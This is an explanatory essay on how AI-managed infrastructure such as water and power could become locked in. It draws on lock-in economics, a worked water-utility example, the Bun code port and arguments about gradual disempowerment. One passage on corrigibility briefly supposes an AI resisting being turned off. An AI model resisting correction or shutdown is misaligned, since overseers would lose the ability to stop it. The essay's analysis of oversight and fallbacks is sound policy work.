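# Reversibility, legibility and human-operable fallbacks as safeguards against lock-in in AI-managed infrastructure

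## What AI-managed infrastructure is and what the three safeguards are meant to do

AI-managed infrastructure is an essential service, such as electricity, water, transport, payments or hospital care, in which an AI system makes the routine operating decisions or determines them in practice. A dispatcher at a power company may still approve every plan, but if she accepts whatever the software produces and has no other way of making a plan, the software is in practice making the decisions.

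People worry about two easily confused risks in AI-managed infrastructure. The first is an outage, in which the service stops because the AI fails or an attacker disables it. The second is lock-in, in which the AI keeps working but changing or removing it has become impractical or impossible, so it stays in place even if people would prefer something else. Everyone notices an outage, but lock-in can develop over years of good service, and people may discover it only when they try to leave.

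Three safeguards are meant to address these worries. Reversibility is the ability to undo a decision and restore an acceptable earlier state or an equivalent one, in time and at a bearable cost. Legibility is the degree to which a stated group of people can understand a system well enough to do a stated task, such as finding a fault or contesting a decision. A human-operable fallback is the equipment, procedures and trained people needed to deliver a stated minimum service without the AI for a stated time. These safeguards serve different purposes, and a utility can have one of them in full while lacking the others.

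### From the pump to the control room

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that act on physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. A wrong output from OT can burn out a motor or empty a reservoir.

In a drinking-water system, for example, a gauge measures the water level in a tank. A small, rugged computer beside the pump compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and starts the pump when the level falls too low. A supervisory system in the control room gathers readings from many such computers, displays them and lets an operator change the setpoints. The archive of past readings and the planning tools sit above the supervisory system, and the business network, which handles billing and payroll, sits above those. Engineers often number these layers from 0 to 5, using a scheme called the Purdue Model.

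*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) matches uses of AI to these layers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from five other countries.

| Layer | What it consists of | At a water utility, for example | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|---|
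| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, flow meter, pump motor, valve | Readings serve to train models and to reveal abnormal behaviour |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units | The computer beside the pump | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | The control-room display of tanks and pumps | Early warning of equipment trouble |
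| 3: site-wide supervisory | Archives of plant data, operations management | Pump timetables, maintenance planning | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Billing, purchasing | Language models and AI agents for office workflows; threat detection |

The agencies' table lists established and potential uses together, so a listed use may not be in operation yet. Predictive machine learning, which learns from past data to forecast or classify, typically belongs in layers 0 to 3, while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically belong in the business layers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in a workshop report that infrastructure operators had relied on AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, but that generative AI and agents that can take actions were new.

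Most of the uses in the table only produce a warning or a recommendation. The exception is layer 1, where a model that balances load acts directly on the equipment. But an AI's layer doesn't reliably indicate how much control it has, because a timetable computed at layer 3 still determines when the pump runs if every layer below carries it out.

### Four grades of authority

A better guide is what the AI may do without a person. One can sort that into four grades:

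- Grade 1: the AI advises, and a person decides and acts.
- Grade 2: the AI acts after a person has approved the particular action.
- Grade 3: the AI acts alone within fixed limits, and people can still override it or run the service themselves.
- Grade 4: the AI acts alone, and no working human route remains.

Grade 1 is common. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and that the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data for managing vegetation. An example of grade 2 comes from Finland, where Timo Lindfors, head of the network business at the IT company Advania, told the trade outlet ETN that industrial customers first want to know what the AI proposes to change in their networks, why, and at what risk. Staff then make the change themselves or let the AI do it. Lindfors knew of no Finnish industrial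 network that AI reconfigures without a person's approval, though this is one supplier's view of one country.

Grade 3 systems also exist. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* covers software that adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings by itself, and software that shifts electricity use to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, the heating-and-cooling software more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Anyone arguing for caution has to account for these potential gains.

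Help Net Security reported in *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) that 37% of industrial organisations surveyed by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could.

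If each organisation counts as one deployment, AI has write access at no more than about a tenth of those surveyed, and roughly another tenth cannot rule it out. The first figure overstates the share at grade 3, because a system that sends a command only after an operator's click also has write access. It is perhaps more striking that some organisations don't know. SANS attributed this to divided responsibility. An AI firm, a cloud host and an automation vendor each supply a part, and none of them documents whether the whole system can command the equipment.

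Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, also describes what the "fixed limits" of grade 3 should be. He would place checks between the AI and the controller that reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value may change, flag anything outside the normal range, and require a person's signature on changes that affect safety.

Other surveys give very different numbers, mostly because they measure different things. Cisco, which sells industrial networking equipment, surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers at large companies and found that 61% were using AI in live industrial operations, with 20% reporting scaled, mature deployments, according to Computer Weekly's *Cisco: Network readiness a determining factor for AI success*. That count includes cameras that inspect products on a production line. Honeywell found that 23% of respondents had autonomous or agentic AI for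 threat detection, according to Trend's *Honeywell*, but such software watches for intruders and does not set valves. Neither figure shows that AI runs a fifth or more of the world's waterworks.

Utility regulators also have little information about how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. Officials described the order to WXXI News as one of the first such efforts in the country (*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). Connecticut's attorney general petitioned for a review. He knew that utilities were using AI, but the extent and scope were not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The operators may not know either. In a survey sponsored by two security vendors, only 11.9% of respondents had formally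 mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation (Nozomi Networks, *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment*, 2026).

Grade 4 is still a projection. None of these surveys identifies an essential service that people have lost all means of running, and engineers have not yet built even a fully autonomous energy plant. POWER's *No Boots on Deck?* presents Yggdrasil, a Norwegian offshore oil and gas project that staff will operate remotely from Stavanger, as its pioneer. The article recommends designs in which human operators keep final authority.

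There are still reasons to take the projection seriously. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Lee (2026) reports that early adopters are already moving AI into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for such plants, so he has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. But a grade 4 system could come about without anyone designing one, because grades 3 and 4 differ mostly in whether the hand controls still work and whether anyone on the shift can use them. A utility could move from grade 3 to grade 4 when its last experienced operator retires, even if its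 software stays the same.

### A water utility with 60 pumping stations

An invented water utility serves a hilly city through 60 pumping stations. Each station lifts water to a tank above its district, and the water flows down from there by gravity. Four schedulers used to decide when each pump would run, but an AI now does this. Every night it forecasts the next day's hourly demand and uses the forecast and the electricity tariff to write a timetable that keeps the tanks full enough and runs the pumps mostly when power is cheap. It sends the timetable to all 60 local controllers, which block any command that would let a tank fall below a quarter full. Nobody approves the timetable, but an operator can override it at any station with her own decision. This arrangement is grade 3. The tanks hold about twelve hours of water, so a bad timetable would not cut off the supply right away.

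The utility depends on the AI as soon as it needs the system to produce the timetable. That dependence becomes lock-in when the utility has no usable way to replace or change the system. Suppose that after eight years the vendor doubles its price. The schedulers have left, the demand records are in a format that only the vendor's software can read, and a rival system would need a year of trial running, during which some districts would lose pressure. These obstacles add to the switching cost, which is everything lost or spent in moving from one system to another, including service lost during the change. If that cost is high enough, the board keeps paying the new price. The utility may never have had much say in the terms. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of electric utilities, notes that smaller companies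 often buy products with the AI already inside and lack the bargaining power to have them adjusted.

Some decisions are harder to reverse than others. The operator can undo last night's timetable by reloading last week's before the tanks run low, although this won't repair a pump that has already burnt out. To undo the purchase itself, the utility needs its records back in a usable form, a replacement that works with the same controllers, and enough money and time to install it. Lindfors wants an AI to present a plan for undoing each change before making it, in case the change causes a fault. This would help a great deal with reversing a timetable but very little with reversing the purchase.

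Legibility depends on who is asking and what they need to do. The night operator has to tell a strange but sensible timetable from a broken one, and a chart of predicted tank levels may help her more than an account of the model's reasoning. A maintenance engineer has to find out why station 41 wears out its motors. Residents of the highest district, where pressure is poor every evening, need to learn whether the AI is saving electricity by letting their pressure drop, and they need to be able to contest it. An explanation, meaning information about why the system produced a particular output, might help any of them, but it is a means to legibility and does not guarantee it. According to CISA and its partners, when legibility is missing, staff take longer to diagnose faults and recovery takes longer.

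To plan a human-operable fallback, a water utility would first commit to a specific level of service with the AI switched off, such as water at working pressure to every hospital and four in five homes for fourteen days. It would then need manual station controls that work without the vendor's cloud, a printed timetable good enough for an ordinary week, and people on every shift who have practised with both. Some districts would get weak pressure in the evening, and the electricity bill would go up. A fallback normally delivers this kind of degraded operation, which means service at reduced capacity, speed or quality while the normal system is unavailable.

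### Where the safeguards come apart

Suppose the vendor publishes its whole method, and it is two pages of arithmetic that any engineer on the staff can check by hand. The system is then fully legible to the engineers, but they still cannot leave it, because the vendor owns the radio links to the stations and the controllers accept only commands that carry its digital signature.

Or suppose the control room has a switch that cuts the AI off within a second. This is a stop control, a means of halting an AI system's actions, but it does not by itself keep the service running. With no timetable and nobody able to write one, the tanks drain, and by the next morning the utility must turn the AI back on or let the taps run dry. The switch gives staff little control over the system because they cannot leave the AI off. Real plants may be close to this position, with or without AI. *CISOs say OT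 will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% of respondents to another SANS survey say they can run their plants by hand for longer than 48 hours.

The utility might also never replace the AI, even if it could do so cheaply and quickly, because nobody can see a reason to. If the residents of the high district cannot find out that the AI causes their poor pressure, they will not ask the board to replace it. In this case, reversibility goes unused because legibility is missing.

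Outage and lock-in also call for different safeguards. The fourteen-day fallback works very well for a two-day failure. It helps much less against a vendor that has doubled its price, because by the fifteenth day the crews are exhausted and there is still no other system to move to. A contract that guarantees the return of all records in an open format, and lets a rival take over within six months, gives the board a real choice of vendor but doesn't help on the night the timetable fails to arrive. Lee asks what operators would do if a market correction made their AI application unavailable overnight. The water utility would need both safeguards, and they would still leave a gap of more than five months, because the fallback lasts fourteen days and the rival could need six months to take over.

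## How a technical system becomes hard to replace

The board of the water utility kept paying the doubled price because leaving would have cost more. Economists and historians have studied this problem for decades, mostly in typewriters and railways. They disagree about how often it does real harm, partly because they use the term "lock-in" for several different things.

### What counts as lock-in

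An arrangement is locked in when it persists because leaving it has become too costly or impossible, even if people would prefer another. Suppose a rival pump scheduler would be worth $20 million more to the utility over its life than the present one, but the switching cost is $30 million. The board would prefer the rival but keeps the present scheduler, so the utility is locked in. If the switching cost were $5 million, the utility would switch.

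The board may also keep its present scheduler simply because it is the best available. From outside, this looks the same as lock-in, because the board stays with one vendor year after year in both cases. The difference is that this board would stay even if switching cost nothing.

A hospital depends on its electricity supplier, but it isn't locked in if it can change supplier within a month. Some writers merge dependence and lock-in. *Position*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, uses "AI lock-in" for a reliance on AI so heavy that people lose skills and are vulnerable when the system becomes unavailable. This definition combines dependence with a loss of skill that makes leaving harder.

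Path dependence concerns how an arrangement came about. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, defines it as the dependence of economic outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, not just on current conditions. His main example is the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson took it from the horse-drawn coal tramways where he had gained his experience, and over half of the world's railway routes now use it. A path-dependent arrangement may work well and be easy to replace, and a buyer can be locked in without any historical accident, for instance when one vendor buys all its rivals.

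### How a lead of three becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur explains how a small early lead can turn into lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep to one side, the better that side becomes for the next driver. Eventually everyone drives on the same side, but nobody could have predicted which side, because a chance event as small as a dog running into the road at the right moment might have settled it.

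His model, which he published in its best-known form in 1989, replaces the two sides of the road with two technologies, A and B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, pick one and keep it. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, but everyone also gains from earlier adopters, who leave behind experience and improved designs. Let n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> be the numbers who have already chosen each. In a version with small numbers, the payoffs are:

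- Someone who leans towards A gets 10 + n<sub>A</sub> from A and 8 + n<sub>B</sub> from B.
- Someone who leans towards B gets 8 + n<sub>A</sub> from A and 10 + n<sub>B</sub> from B.

A person who leans towards B will choose A only if 8 + n<sub>A</sub> is greater than 10 + n<sub>B</sub>, that is, if A leads by more than two adopters. In the table, B stays at five adopters while A's lead grows.

| Earlier adopters of A and B | Leans towards A: payoff from A, from B | Leans towards B: payoff from A, from B | Next choice |
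|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 15, 13 | 13, 15 | Each follows taste |
| 7 and 5 | 17, 13 | 15, 15 | A tie for those who lean towards B |
| 8 and 5 | 18, 13 | 16, 15 | Everyone chooses A |
| 15 and 5 | 25, 13 | 23, 15 | Everyone chooses A, by a wider margin |

Once A leads by three, even people who prefer B choose A, so A's lead can only grow. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the same happens if B gets three ahead.

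If adopters follow their own taste when the payoffs tie, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one, until one technology is three adopters ahead. Mathematicians call this a random walk with absorbing barriers. Lock-in is certain eventually and takes nine adopters on average. A technology that gets one adopter ahead wins two times out of three. In the version that Puffert prints, each adopter adds only 0.1 to the payoff, so the lead must exceed 20. Lock-in is still certain, but it takes 441 adopters on average.

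By the same arithmetic, delay makes it more expensive to bring people back to B. For someone who leans towards B, A's advantage is its lead minus two. When A leads by three, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 is enough. When A leads by 100, the subsidy must exceed 98. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) therefore concludes that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change such an outcome.

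In this example, neither technology is better for everyone, and lock-in disappoints only half of the adopters. Arthur also gave a version with a worse result, in which everybody starts with a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B. Each adopter then raises the payoff of the technology they choose, by 0.1 for A or 0.3 for B. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adopters, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if those 90 had chosen it.

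These results depend on assumptions that don't always hold. In Arthur's model, adopters cannot wait, because their old machines have worn out. They gain nothing from people who adopt later, so they have no reason to forecast what others will choose. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

### The typewriter keyboard and the case against lock-in

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the famous example of the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, an American printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error to stop its type bars from jamming. By the 1880s rival designs avoided jamming in other ways. But touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, was adapted to QWERTY from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. At the start of the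 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, yet by the mid-1890s the layout was becoming the industry standard.

David identified three causes. The typist's skill had to match the machine, which he called technical interrelatedness. A layout became cheaper to use as more people used it. The investment in training was hard to reverse, because typists could not easily swap one set of habits for another. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

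David also cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. According to Puffert, they showed that claims of a dramatic advantage rested on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert cites a higher estimate of about 10 percent but accepts that retraining everyone would cost more than it gained. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finding that QWERTY was highly efficient for the needs of its time.

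The two critics then generalised their objection. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree: an early choice still shapes what people do, but it causes no loss.
- Second-degree: an early choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it, and changing it is costly.
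- Third-degree: the outcome is worse and also remediable, meaning that a feasible way of recognising and reaching a better one exists or existed, and people did not take it.

They argue that only the last is a market failure, and that its conditions are very restrictive. In Arthur's version where B ends up better, adopters would all choose B if they could see the payoffs and knew that many others would follow. If only B's owner could see the payoffs, she could sell below cost to the first customers and recover the money later. A harmful and remediable lock-in therefore requires somebody who knows enough to choose correctly but fails to profit from that knowledge, while the adopters know little beyond their own next payoff.

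This is a good objection to the common inference that if something better exists, not switching is a mistake. The water board is right not to switch, because switching would gain it $20 million and cost $30 million. Anyone who claims that a particular lock-in is a mistake today has to show a way to switch that would gain more than it costs.

But the objection does not show that people rarely get stuck. Liebowitz and Margolis grant that regrettable choices persist, and they classify them as second-degree path dependence. Puffert replies that the cases that interested David and Arthur usually involved poor foresight, which is normal when a technology is new. If a city lets an AI run its pumps and discovers ten years later that it can't afford to stop, it is still stuck, even if the original decision was reasonable.

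Switching costs can also depend on who owns the parts of a system, as they largely did for British railways, which hauled small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's finding that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent on the investment. Too little of that return would have gone to the railways, because collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulation obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would arrive only once a large share of the fleet had changed. After the Second World War the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and a remedy soon followed.

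The three degrees also miss harm that doesn't change total gains and losses. When a vendor doubles its price, much of the effect is to move money from the utility's customers to the vendor, and the total may hardly change. Puffert similarly points out that the scheme leaves out winners and losers. In the utility's case, the owner whom the critics expect to rescue everyone is the vendor, which profits from the lock-in. A far-sighted buyer with enough bargaining power would demand protection before signing.

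### The Collingridge dilemma

Poor foresight and rising costs together create a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is expensive, slow and difficult. Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that people can correct cheaply once they find a mistake.

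In Arthur's model, the subsidy is cheapest when A leads by three, but at that point there have been too few adoptions to give anyone much evidence on whether A is the better technology. A regulator who waits for good evidence may face a lead of 100, which would take a larger subsidy to overcome.

The dilemma is weaker than the law it is sometimes taken to be. It concerns the *effects* of a technology, and many obstacles to replacing the technology are visible much earlier. In its first year, the water utility could have known that its demand records were going into a format only the vendor could read, even though it could not have known that station 41 would wear out its motors.

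### Four ways the cost of leaving rises

The utility's $30 million built up gradually. Four processes typically produce such a sum. Opacity makes it harder to work out what a replacement must do, and irreversible changes make it harder to install one.

One reason a technical system becomes hard to replace is that people come to rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright: with enough users, every observable behaviour of a system will have somebody depending on it, whether or not it is documented. Suppose an AI managing a water network fills one district's tank before dawn because electricity is cheap then, and a dialysis clinic there schedules its heaviest water use for six in the morning. If this isn't in any contract, a replacement could meet every written requirement and still leave the clinic short of water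 by filling the tank at noon. An engineer might find such a rule in the code of ordinary software, but a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on a very large number of fitted values, and often the only way to find the rule is to watch what the system does.

The utility next loses its staff's knowledge. The four schedulers knew which valve sticks in frost and which reading to distrust. They could have told a new vendor what to build and noticed when its first timetables were wrong. When they retire, the utility loses its cheapest source of information about its own requirements. David's typists had the opposite problem, because they kept their knowledge but it fitted only one machine. Both problems make replacement more expensive, because somebody has to pay for people to learn what they need to know.

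While the old control panels are still in the stations, a utility can go back to manual scheduling with some training and a few weeks of poor pressure. Once a contractor has removed the panels and the utility has given up its telephone lines to the stations, it would have to buy them again, and the equipment may no longer be on sale. Removal often looks sensible because it saves maintenance money in this year's budget, and the utility faces the cost of replacement only if it later wants to stop using the new system.

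Finally, other systems come to depend on the AI. In the third year the utility connects the AI's forecasts to its electricity purchasing, in the fifth to its maintenance planning, and in the seventh the city's fire service begins to use the predicted tank levels. Each link is useful, but a replacement must support all of them on the same day, or someone must build temporary converters between the old system and the new one. Railways show how long such dependence can last. Puffert observes that none of the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use, but track and wheels wear out at different times, so each new part has to fit the old ones. Spain has kept a different gauge from France because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

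### A tax system from the 1960s

The Individual Master File, a government computer system, illustrates most of these processes. It holds individual taxpayers' accounts at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which began running it in the early 1960s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed ageing federal systems in 2016 and listed the Master File among the oldest, at about 56 years old. Much of it was in assembly language, a low-level code that is difficult to write and maintain.

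The IRS has tried several times to replace it. A broad modernisation programme failed in 1997, when the agency's technology chief, Arthur Gross, conceded that new systems costing about $4 billion did not work in practice. A later project, the Customer Account Data Engine, began processing some of the simpler tax returns in 2004, but the IRS stopped extending it and started a successor. The successor introduced daily instead of weekly updates in 2012, but the old code remained at the centre of the system. In January 2023 the GAO reported that the IRS had suspended work needed for the replacement and moved the staff to other priorities. The target completion date, previously 2030, was now unknown.

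Equipment explains little here, because the IRS has renewed its mainframes while keeping the software, much as railways renewed their track and kept the gauge. Staff knowledge matters more, since few young programmers learn assembly language. The code also incorporates decades of changes in tax law, and many other IRS processes depend on its output. Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly ask whether a replacement was ever worth its price, given that the old system still processes the nation's returns. Even so, the IRS spent $4 billion without replacing a system whose instructions a specialist can at least read line by line.

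### Does AI make leaving cheaper?

If AI can read old code and write new code quickly, it might undo much of this. The strongest evidence so far comes from Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it with AI from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The port took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime, and says the team would never have done that.

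He first worked out a translation guide with Anthropic's model Claude and tried it on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, and two others, which saw only the proposed change, looked for mistakes in it. Further rounds fixed compilation errors and test failures until the whole test suite passed on every platform.

Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known software developer whom Willison (2026) quoted in May, made the strong claim that programming languages used to create lock-in and increasingly do not. Sumner has an interest in the story, since Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model. But Willison (2026) checked Anthropic's coding tool in July and found the Rust version inside, so the port runs in production on many machines. AI very likely made switching easier, since a move that Sumner had regarded as practically impossible took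 two weeks.

However, the port depended on Bun's existing test suite, which was written in a third language and made nearly 1.4 million separate checks on one Linux system. The suite was in effect a very detailed written account of what Bun must do, and a machine could apply it without asking anyone. The port went wrong where that account had gaps, which is another, small-scale example of reliance on unwritten behaviour. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since repaired. In one, a placeholder left in the translation cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. In another, the new program crashed on a stray final byte in certain text, which the old one had ignored.

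A waterworks has no such test suite. Its engineers can write down that no tank may fall below a quarter full, but nobody has recorded how the dialysis clinic uses water. The engineers also can't tolerate as many failures. Bun's tests failed on build after build before the port was ready, which used up only some computer time, whereas a failed trial on live pumps can leave a district without water. Users who disliked the new Bun could stay on the old version, but returning a waterworks to its earlier software would not repair a burst main.

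Replaying old records is a better test of a replacement system in some services than in others. An engineer can feed last year's tax returns to an old system and a new one and compare every refund, because the returns would have been the same whichever software processed them. This works less well for a water utility's pump scheduler, because tonight's pumping affects tomorrow's tank levels, and the utility's records show only how the tanks behaved under the old scheduler. The utility can simulate its pipes, but the simulation includes only the behaviour that someone knew to put in. Running the new scheduler beside the old one without giving it control also doesn't show how the tanks would respond to it, and droughts or burst mains may not occur during the trial.

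AI may still cut the cost of leaving considerably. It can read old code, suggest tests and document interfaces, which would reduce the first two of the four costs wherever a readable record exists. But it can't put back a control panel that a contractor has scrapped. Sumner's team also had the source code and the right to change it, and the water utility has neither.

A buyer who counts on AI to move off a system later needs that AI to be available when the time comes. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a meeting with Sumner after the port, when the model that had done the work was unavailable because of US export controls.

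## The argument that dependence on AI infrastructure could become permanent

A water utility that faces a switching cost of $30 million can still leave its vendor if it finds $30 million. Several writers on AI risk make a stronger claim, which is that a whole society could come to rely on AI so heavily that it could no longer change course at all. Applied to infrastructure, their argument has four premises:

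1. Competition pushes operators to delegate decisions to AI.
2. Delegation removes the alternatives, meaning trained staff, tools and older equipment.
3. Without alternatives, nobody can use a legal right to switch the AI off.
4. Dependence on AI creates a need for more AI, so the condition reinforces itself.

The conclusion is that society loses the ability to change course. All four premises have to hold, so modest doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the argument. Someone who thinks each premise is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should think this route to the conclusion is about 24 percent likely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step toward permanent disempowerment needs its own argument.

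### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest version of this argument. It attributes how well economies and governments serve people partly to deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly to the fact that these institutions depend on people. Firms need workers, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of US economic output for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

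If AI does the work people do now, the need for people shrinks, and so does the incentive to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", whose governments live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Firms, officials and consumers can bring this about by continuing to make choices that suit them at the time, even if no AI seeks power.

People might even grow richer while losing their say over what the economy produces, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is closer to what could happen in infrastructure, where lock-in can develop during years of good service.

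### Does competition force operators to delegate?

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand over control. An expert takes years to train, but a firm can copy an AI for the cost of the computing. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the same argument about managers and armies. In their account, nobody sets out to surrender authority, but each handover saves time or money, and anyone who refuses loses to a rival who accepts.

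This argument fits electricity trading and freight much better than waterworks. Residents usually can't buy tap water from a second company, so an inefficient water utility stays in business and its customers pay more. The utility still faces pressure to delegate to AI, but that pressure builds more slowly. The city council wants lower bills, the regulator compares the utility's costs with those of its neighbours, and retiring schedulers are hard to replace.

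A monopoly can resist these pressures if its owner is willing to pay. The competition premise is therefore strong for services with real rivals but much weaker for local monopolies. Public authorities have the most room to require safeguards in those monopolies, but they have to justify the extra cost to voters.

### Does delegation remove the alternatives?

Alternatives to an AI system can start to disappear before it is installed, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If a utility expects AI to write its pump timetables within five years, it has little reason to train a scheduler for a thirty-year career, and students have little reason to choose that career. The resulting shortage of schedulers becomes a reason to buy the AI.

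Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they would need to take back control. In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kim and colleagues trace the problem from individuals' fading skills to national infrastructure failures. They worry particularly that a service disruption or geopolitical conflict could cut a country off from AI it relies on, and they want preparations to begin before such dependencies become irreversible.

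One objection is that competing suppliers preserve choice. If five vendors sell interchangeable pump schedulers, the utility can leave any one of them. Competition is a very good answer to dependence on one company, but it doesn't help much if the public wants to run the service without AI, because none of the five may offer a way to do that. The vendors may also rent the same underlying AI model, in which case a fault in the model could disable the utility's scheduler and every replacement, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

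A different objection is that AI can explain old systems and rebuild them, as the Bun port suggests. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* offers a partial reply. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) separates three dependencies that an organisation can have:

- System lock-in ties its software to a particular platform.
- Infrastructure lock-in ties its computing to a particular provider.
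- Software production lock-in ties the way it makes software to particular AI models and tools.

A utility that uses AI to rewrite its scheduler no longer depends on its old vendor, but it may then need the AI to maintain the new code. This is still progress if the utility can choose among several AI models. That choice may be enough for a board that only wants a better vendor, but it doesn't restore the utility's ability to work without AI.

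The objection is stronger if the AI rebuilds human alternatives. It could turn forty years of pump records into a training course, or explain a manual control panel to an engineer who has never used one. The argument for permanent dependence doesn't rule this out. But operators would have to pay for the course and keep people who have taken it on staff, and anticipatory disinvestment is a reason to expect that many won't.

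### When a legal right to switch off cannot be used

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that essential infrastructure and markets could become so entangled with AI that nobody could separate them "without risking collapse". They compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense costs. Suppose a regulator has the legal power to ban a water utility's AI, but a ban would empty the city's tanks within a day. The regulator will not impose the ban, and its threats to do so will stop working because the vendor can also work out what would happen.

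Making the AI obedient doesn't remove this dependence. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant called current technical plans necessary but not sufficient, and another pointed to corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown. Corrigibility would matter a great deal if an AI resisted being turned off, but for a pump scheduler it only means that operators can reliably stop the system, and they would still need a way to keep the water running.

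The most familiar objection is that people already depend on electricity without having lost political control over it. Britain nationalised its electricity industry in the 1940s and began selling it off in 1990, and neither change required turning off the supply. Governments can also change what fuel power stations burn and what they may charge.

This objection defeats any argument that infers loss of control directly from dependence. It also shows a flaw in the comparison that Hendrycks and colleagues make, because a country that cannot switch its grid off can still replace it piece by piece while it keeps running. A utility could replace AI in the same way if it can take stations out of AI control one at a time.

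A fairly strong reply is that electricity never replaced the engineers, regulators and legislators who reformed the electricity industry, whereas AI might replace some of them. If the regulator relies on an AI to judge the utility's plans, and the utility relies on an AI to work out whether it could manage without one, the people responsible for making the change lack an independent view of whether they can. How reassuring the electricity comparison is therefore depends on whether people keep the jobs of understanding and reforming the system, even if they stop running it.

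Critics can also say that none of this is new. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* notes that even a supermajority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably make a company turn off a data centre, and certainly not quickly, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way. These obstacles differ from dependence because a majority can try to remove them by changing the law. A new law won't help if the majority already has the legal right to turn off the data centre but can't do so without cutting off water to hospitals.

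People can also delegate to AI without losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who have delegated a great deal may keep effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales supposes that AI systems will acquire substantial power but treats whether humans would lose theirs as a separate question.

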